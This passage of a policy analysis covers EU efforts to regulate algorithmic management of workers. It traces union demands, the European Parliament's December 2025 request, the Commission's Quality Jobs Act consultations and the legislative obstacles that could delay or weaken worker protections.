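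Other evidence suggests that workers need real influence. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, by the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD (TUAC), cites Nordic research in which the harm was smaller where workers had substantial influence over company decisions. It adds that 63 per cent of firms in an OECD survey said they consulted workers, but that they mainly consulted managers.

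In March 2025, the Italian communications union SLC-CGIL and the outsourcing company Konecta Italia signed Italy's first company-level agreement on AI. According to Partnership on AI's *How an Italian trade union won AI protections for call center workers*, sector-level bargaining and laws that require negotiation over new technology gave the union meaningful leverage. A right to consultation alone would probably have given it less.

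Bans on surveillance may not stop algorithmic management from centralising knowledge and reducing workers' power. Krzywdzinski (2024), in *Between control and participation*, found both effects in a conventional workplace where managers were not trying to build a surveillance regime. A list of forbidden data would do little to prevent this, but giving workers a say in the system's design might.

### How the rights could fail

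Many workers may never use their new rights. The British Communication Workers Union (CWU) surveyed its telecoms and financial services members in 2024. CWU's *T&FS* reports that 95 per cent had not tried to find out how a particular technology at work functions, and 79.3 per cent were unaware of new technology and of their ability to challenge it. Rights that representatives can use on everyone's behalf are therefore likely to matter more than rights each worker has to claim.

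**Reviewers may approve whatever the software says.** People tend to trust a computer's advice, a habit known as automation bias. A supervisor who has to approve 30 bonuses in an afternoon will probably accept most of the scores. Many would also find it hard to question them. When the OECD surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, one of their main concerns was that they couldn't follow the logic of the tools' decisions.

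The European Parliament recognises the danger and insists that oversight must not be a formality. ETUC would also make employers responsible for procedures against automation bias, and would protect managers who decide not to follow the software. That protection is important because a supervisor who regularly overrides an expensive new system may fear for their job. Aloisi and De Stefano want the review to be independent, whereas Parliament's text would apparently let a manager review their own decision. The EU could also make employers record how often reviewers change a result, since a review that never changes one is probably worthless.

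Co-op Legal Services, a British firm, uses AI to grade staff calls against more than 50 criteria, according to Tech Times UK's *You Are Being Watched* (2026). An employer could explain a score by giving an agent the full list of criteria, and the agent still might not know why a particular call went badly. The European Parliament asks for explanations that are "meaningful and comprehensible", which is the right aim but leaves the courts to decide much of what that requires. A useful explanation would identify the calls that lowered the score and what the agent could have done differently. If the software is too opaque for anyone to work that out, the employer arguably shouldn't use it to set pay.

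**Vendors' trade secrets.** An employer may not know how the software it has bought works, and the vendor may refuse to tell. This would obstruct the full access ETUC demands, and neither its resolution nor Parliament's annex explains how to solve the problem. The 2002 directive on information and consultation partly addresses it by forbidding representatives and their experts to pass on what an employer tells them in confidence. But the directive also lets employers withhold information whose disclosure would seriously harm the business. Aloisi and De Stefano would keep the employer responsible even when a vendor supplies the software, and hold vendors accountable for flawed systems. Employers would then have a good reason to demand the necessary information before they buy.

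The most practical obstacle may be that unions cannot afford technical experts. ETUC wants a legal right to outside experts at the employer's expense, plus employer-funded training for representatives. The European Parliament lists "the assistance of experts" among the subjects for consultation but doesn't decide who pays. It wants protection at least equal to the Platform Work Directive's, which makes larger platforms pay for experts, so the Commission could reasonably require other large employers to do the same. Small firms would need a cheaper arrangement, perhaps an expert shared across a sector.

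UNI Europa's retail project suggests what unions need in the meantime. The federation used EU funding to run workshops and training sessions and to produce a handbook for unions, workers' representatives and safety representatives. For the project's guide, UNI Europa (2025) interviewed people from unions such as Germany's ver.di and Britain's GMB, as well as members of European works councils, which represent staff in multinational companies. The project had the fairly basic aims of raising awareness among workers, training their representatives and making unions better at bargaining over AI. UNI Europa has described what the project did, but not whether it led to new agreements in shops.

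Unions can also draw on each other's work. UNI Europa and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung have built a database of AI clauses from 23 collective agreements, according to OECD Global Deal's *Responsible adoption of artificial intelligence through collective bargaining*. ETUC published a manual on challenging algorithmic management in September 2025, though Eurofound's *European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes guide on algorithmic management* (2025) notes that the manual concentrates on platform work. These resources can help a shop steward draft a clause on predictive scheduling, but someone still has to examine a particular scheduler and its data to find out whether it treats part-time staff unfairly.

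## How have the European Parliament and the Commission responded?

The European Parliament voted in December 2025 to ask the Commission for a proposal on algorithmic management. The Commission is supposed to respond in the Quality Jobs Act, which also deals with subcontracting, safety, training and enforcement. It had still not published the act in early December 2026.

### What Parliament can and can't demand

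Unlike members of most national parliaments, members of the European Parliament can't introduce bills, because EU laws normally start with a proposal from the Commission. Parliament can ask the Commission for a proposal through a legislative-initiative report, under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

The request needs 361 votes, a majority of Parliament's 720 seats, so an absence or abstention has the same effect as a vote against. According to Inside Privacy, the Commission must then answer within three months, but it has no duty to propose legislation. If it agrees to the request, it must submit a proposal within twelve months or announce one in its next work programme. If it refuses, it must explain why in detail.

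The right to disconnect, which would let workers ignore messages outside working hours, shows how little a request from Parliament can achieve. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised in 2019 to answer such requests with legislation, and Pape notes that Parliament asked for a directive in January 2021. Unions and employers then tried to negotiate their own agreement, but the talks failed in late 2023. The Commission later held a two-stage consultation, but it had still made no proposal almost six years after Parliament's vote.

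### Buła's report

Andrzej Buła, a Polish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), drafted the report on algorithmic management for Parliament's employment committee. The June 2025 draft called for a directive. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, thought the draft directive's definition of algorithmic management "incredibly broad", since it would cover many systems that companies already use, including some without AI. The unions wanted the directive to cover these systems.

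The Commission had at that point promised to look into the subject but had not decided what form its initiative would take, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament’s Committee on Employment and Social Affairs sets out views*. Agence Europe reported that when the committee debated the draft on 15 July, all the political groups supported a regulatory framework and insisted on transparency and human supervision of sensitive decisions.

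ETUC sent members of Parliament the joint demand for a dedicated directive in a letter of 13 October, four weeks before the committee voted. UNI Europa's own statements from the period were about AI at work more generally.

The committee adopted the report on 11 November by 41 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions. The full Parliament adopted it on 17 December with 451 votes in favour (90 more than needed), 45 against and 153 abstentions. A smaller share of members supported it in the plenary than in the committee, and almost a quarter of those who took part abstained, compared with about 8 per cent in the committee. The totals don't show whether the abstainers found the text too strict or too weak.

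The text contained points that favoured unions and others that favoured employers. The European Parliament wanted the rules to apply to every worker and employer, and to protect people hired through an intermediary as well as direct employees. This matters to UNI Europa, whose sectors include temporary agency work. Employers could cite the statement that these technologies should be "meticulously overseen rather than restrained", and the repeated warnings about burdens on small firms.

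### From "legislative proposal" to "proposal"

A late amendment from the EPP, Buła's own group, changed Parliament's call for a "legislative proposal" into a call for a "proposal". The EPP is the largest group, and the Social Democrats, liberals, Greens and Left together have too few seats to reach the 361 votes needed. Supporters of a law therefore needed either the EPP or parties further to the right.

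A "legislative proposal" would have to be for a binding law, while a "proposal" could also be for a recommendation, which governments may ignore. Parliament also attached conditions, asking the Commission to carry out an impact assessment first, covering the effects on competitiveness and small firms, and to base the proposal on the results. The annex sets out what a text should contain if the Commission submits one.

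The change was smaller than it looks, because Parliament kept Article 153, which provides for directives, as a legal basis. The other article it cited, Article 16 on data protection, doesn't specify a type of legal act. The Commission could answer with a recommendation and say it had made a proposal, but it would have trouble saying it had followed the legal basis Parliament chose.

Many summaries miss that Parliament's request does not contain the word "directive". Pape's July 2026 briefing for members of Parliament, for example, reports that Parliament "called for a directive", which is a fair reading of the legal basis. Parliament also did not ask for a separate law, so a chapter in a wider law would satisfy its request.

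ETUC still treated the vote as a victory. In a statement republished by industriAll Europe, it called on the Commission to propose binding legislation on AI at work within the Quality Jobs Act.

### The Roadmap and the Commission's reply

The Commission had started its own process before Parliament voted. On 4 December 2025 it presented the Quality Jobs Roadmap, a policy paper with no legal force, and began consulting unions and employers on the planned Act. The European Commission's *Improving the quality of jobs in the EU* (2025) says both steps were meant to boost productivity, prosperity and competitiveness.

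Article 154 of the treaty requires this consultation. The Commission must consult the social partners twice before it proposes social legislation, first on the possible direction of EU action and then on the content of its planned proposal. The first round ran until 29 January 2026. From the start, the Commission left open what form the future Act would take. Agence Europe described it as either one piece of legislation or a package of initiatives, "not all of them legislative".

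The Commission replied to Parliament on 10 March 2026, a week before the three-month deadline. It repeated its general commitment "to respond with a legislative act" to requests under Article 225, but made this subject to proportionality, to the principle that the EU should act only where member states can't do so well enough themselves, and to the outcome of the consultation. Agence Europe concluded that the Commission was keeping its intentions vague. The Commission had not refused to legislate, but it hadn't said what the law would require or whether algorithmic management would have its own law. The Commission also wrote that EU action should "support and enable the take-up of AI at work", an aim that employers share and that could conflict with strict limits on monitoring.

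### What unions and employers told the Commission

Twelve trade union organisations and 22 employers' organisations replied to the first consultation. In its reply of 28 January, ETUC asked for binding legislation in six areas, including algorithmic management, telework, subcontracting and safety.

BusinessEurope (2026) was "not convinced" that one Act should tackle so many issues, and thought the EU should act only where it adds value. It wanted the Commission to simplify existing laws instead, including the Platform Work Directive. The unions want to extend that directive's protections to every workplace, while the employers want to make it less demanding before most countries have any experience of applying it.

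BusinessEurope also strongly opposed the consultation document's idea of a mandatory threshold for collective agreement coverage. The threshold is unrelated to algorithmic management, but if one law covers both subjects, a dispute over one could delay the other.

The Commission opened the second consultation on 20 July and closed it on 28 September. Under the treaty, it holds a second round only if it considers EU action advisable, so by July it had in effect decided to act. *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (European Commission, 2026) lists algorithmic management first among five priorities. The aims are to make automated decisions "more transparent and human-centred" and to protect employees from excessive monitoring.

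Those aims fit much of what the unions want, but they are so broad that a weak law could also fit them, such as one that only required employers to tell call-centre agents that software scores them. Pape adds that the Commission could seek to reduce administrative burdens and clarify how new rules would interact with existing ones.

ETUC said in its response, which industriAll Europe republished, that the consultation covered the right issues but the proposals were not ambitious enough. It complained that the Commission often listed non-legislative action as an option, and said experience showed that such action would not bring the change workers need.

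After the second round, the social partners could have negotiated an agreement themselves. The treaty gives them nine months to reach one, and Article 155 allows them to ask the EU to make it binding. The failed talks on the right to disconnect give unions little reason to try this again. New talks would also have made a Commission proposal on the same subject in December very unlikely.

### Separate directive, chapter or guidance

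The Commission had not confirmed the final structure of the Quality Jobs Act by late August, according to *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (Angene, 2026). The Commission could propose a single directive covering everything or split the subjects between several instruments, and it might not propose new measures in all five areas.

ETUC asked for a separate directive. Parliament and the governments could negotiate it on its own merits, and nobody could give up human review in exchange for a deal on subcontracting. But if the directive met opposition, it would have no wider package to help it pass, at a time when the Commission has promised to cut companies' administrative burdens by 25 per cent.

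A chapter in a wider directive now looks more likely than a separate directive. money.ro's *UE pregătește noi reguli pentru piața muncii* (2026) described the use of AI and algorithms in managing staff as one of the most important chapters of the future legislation. At the end of November, Aloisi and De Stefano also expected a chapter on the subject. The unions would lose nothing legally, since a chapter binds governments as firmly as a separate directive does. The Platform Work Directive's rules on algorithms are themselves a chapter. The risk is that negotiators can shorten a chapter more easily than they can abandon a whole law.

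The Commission could also amend the Platform Work Directive, the fallback that Tea Jarc of ETUC mentioned. This is risky because once the Commission reopens a directive, governments and members of Parliament can weaken it as well as extend it. BusinessEurope has already asked for the Platform Work Directive to be simplified.

Guidance would be the quickest option, since the Commission can issue it without a vote in Parliament or among governments. It could help a small shop work out which existing rules apply to its scheduling software, but a cashier could not take an employer to court for ignoring it. Parliament wants guidance for particular sectors and for small firms, but in addition to its proposal. In its timeline for the Act, the Commission likewise mentions a possible new law that "could come with additional non-legislative initiatives". The worst realistic outcome for the unions is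 probably a law on subcontracting and only guidance on algorithmic management.

### Early December 2026

Aloisi and De Stefano reported that Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for the Act, hoped the Commission would adopt it in early December. But Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026), dated 7 December, gave the expected publication date as 15 December. If the Commission keeps to that date, it will answer Parliament's request two days before the twelve-month limit.

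According to the same report's headline, trade unionists were asking the Commission to rework the Act. The Commission had not yet published it, so the unions had presumably learned something of the draft and disliked it. It is unclear from this whether their complaint concerned algorithmic management or another subject.

Other unions were pressing for other measures. On 1 December, 800 workers from construction, transport and logistics, hospitality and the food industry rallied outside the Commission's headquarters. EFBWW, the European federation of building and wood workers, summarised their demands as limits on subcontracting, regulation of labour intermediaries and stronger inspections, a list that did not include algorithmic management. If the Commission decides that it can include only one or two strict chapters, the service unions will be competing with their allies for them.

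Susanna Salovaara, head of the Finnish unions' Brussels office, feared that the political climate would weaken EU rules on the subject, according to Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026). Twelve days later, the office argued in Finunions' *Tekoälyn käyttö työelämässä tarvitsee sitovat pelisäännöt* (2026) that worker participation must mean more than telling workers about a system afterwards.

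### After the proposal

A proposal for a directive would go to Parliament and to the Council, where national governments vote. Both would have to agree on the same text. National parliaments would also have eight weeks to object that the EU should leave the matter to member states.

In Parliament, the employment committee would probably take the lead again. At first reading, a majority of the votes cast is enough, so abstentions would no longer count against the text. The 451 votes in favour in December 2025 are encouraging for the unions, but members were voting on a request that had no direct effect on any employer. A binding text would attract far more lobbying, and the EPP has already managed to soften the wording.

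The Council is harder to predict. Rules on working conditions need a qualified majority there of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. Pape notes that governments differ over labour inspections, workers' representation and collective bargaining, and that these differences resurfaced during the negotiations on the 2022 minimum wage directive and after its adoption. Ireland, which chairs the Council until the end of 2026, has promised to lead a discussion on quality jobs. With publication due in mid-December, most of the early work would fall to Lithuania, which takes over in January.

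The Platform Work Directive took five years from the Commission's proposal in December 2021 to the deadline for member states to transpose it. Governments twice failed to approve a deal with Parliament before they accepted one in March 2024. The directive became law that autumn, and member states then had two years to transpose it. At the same pace, workers would be able to use new rights under a directive on algorithmic management from about the end of 2031.
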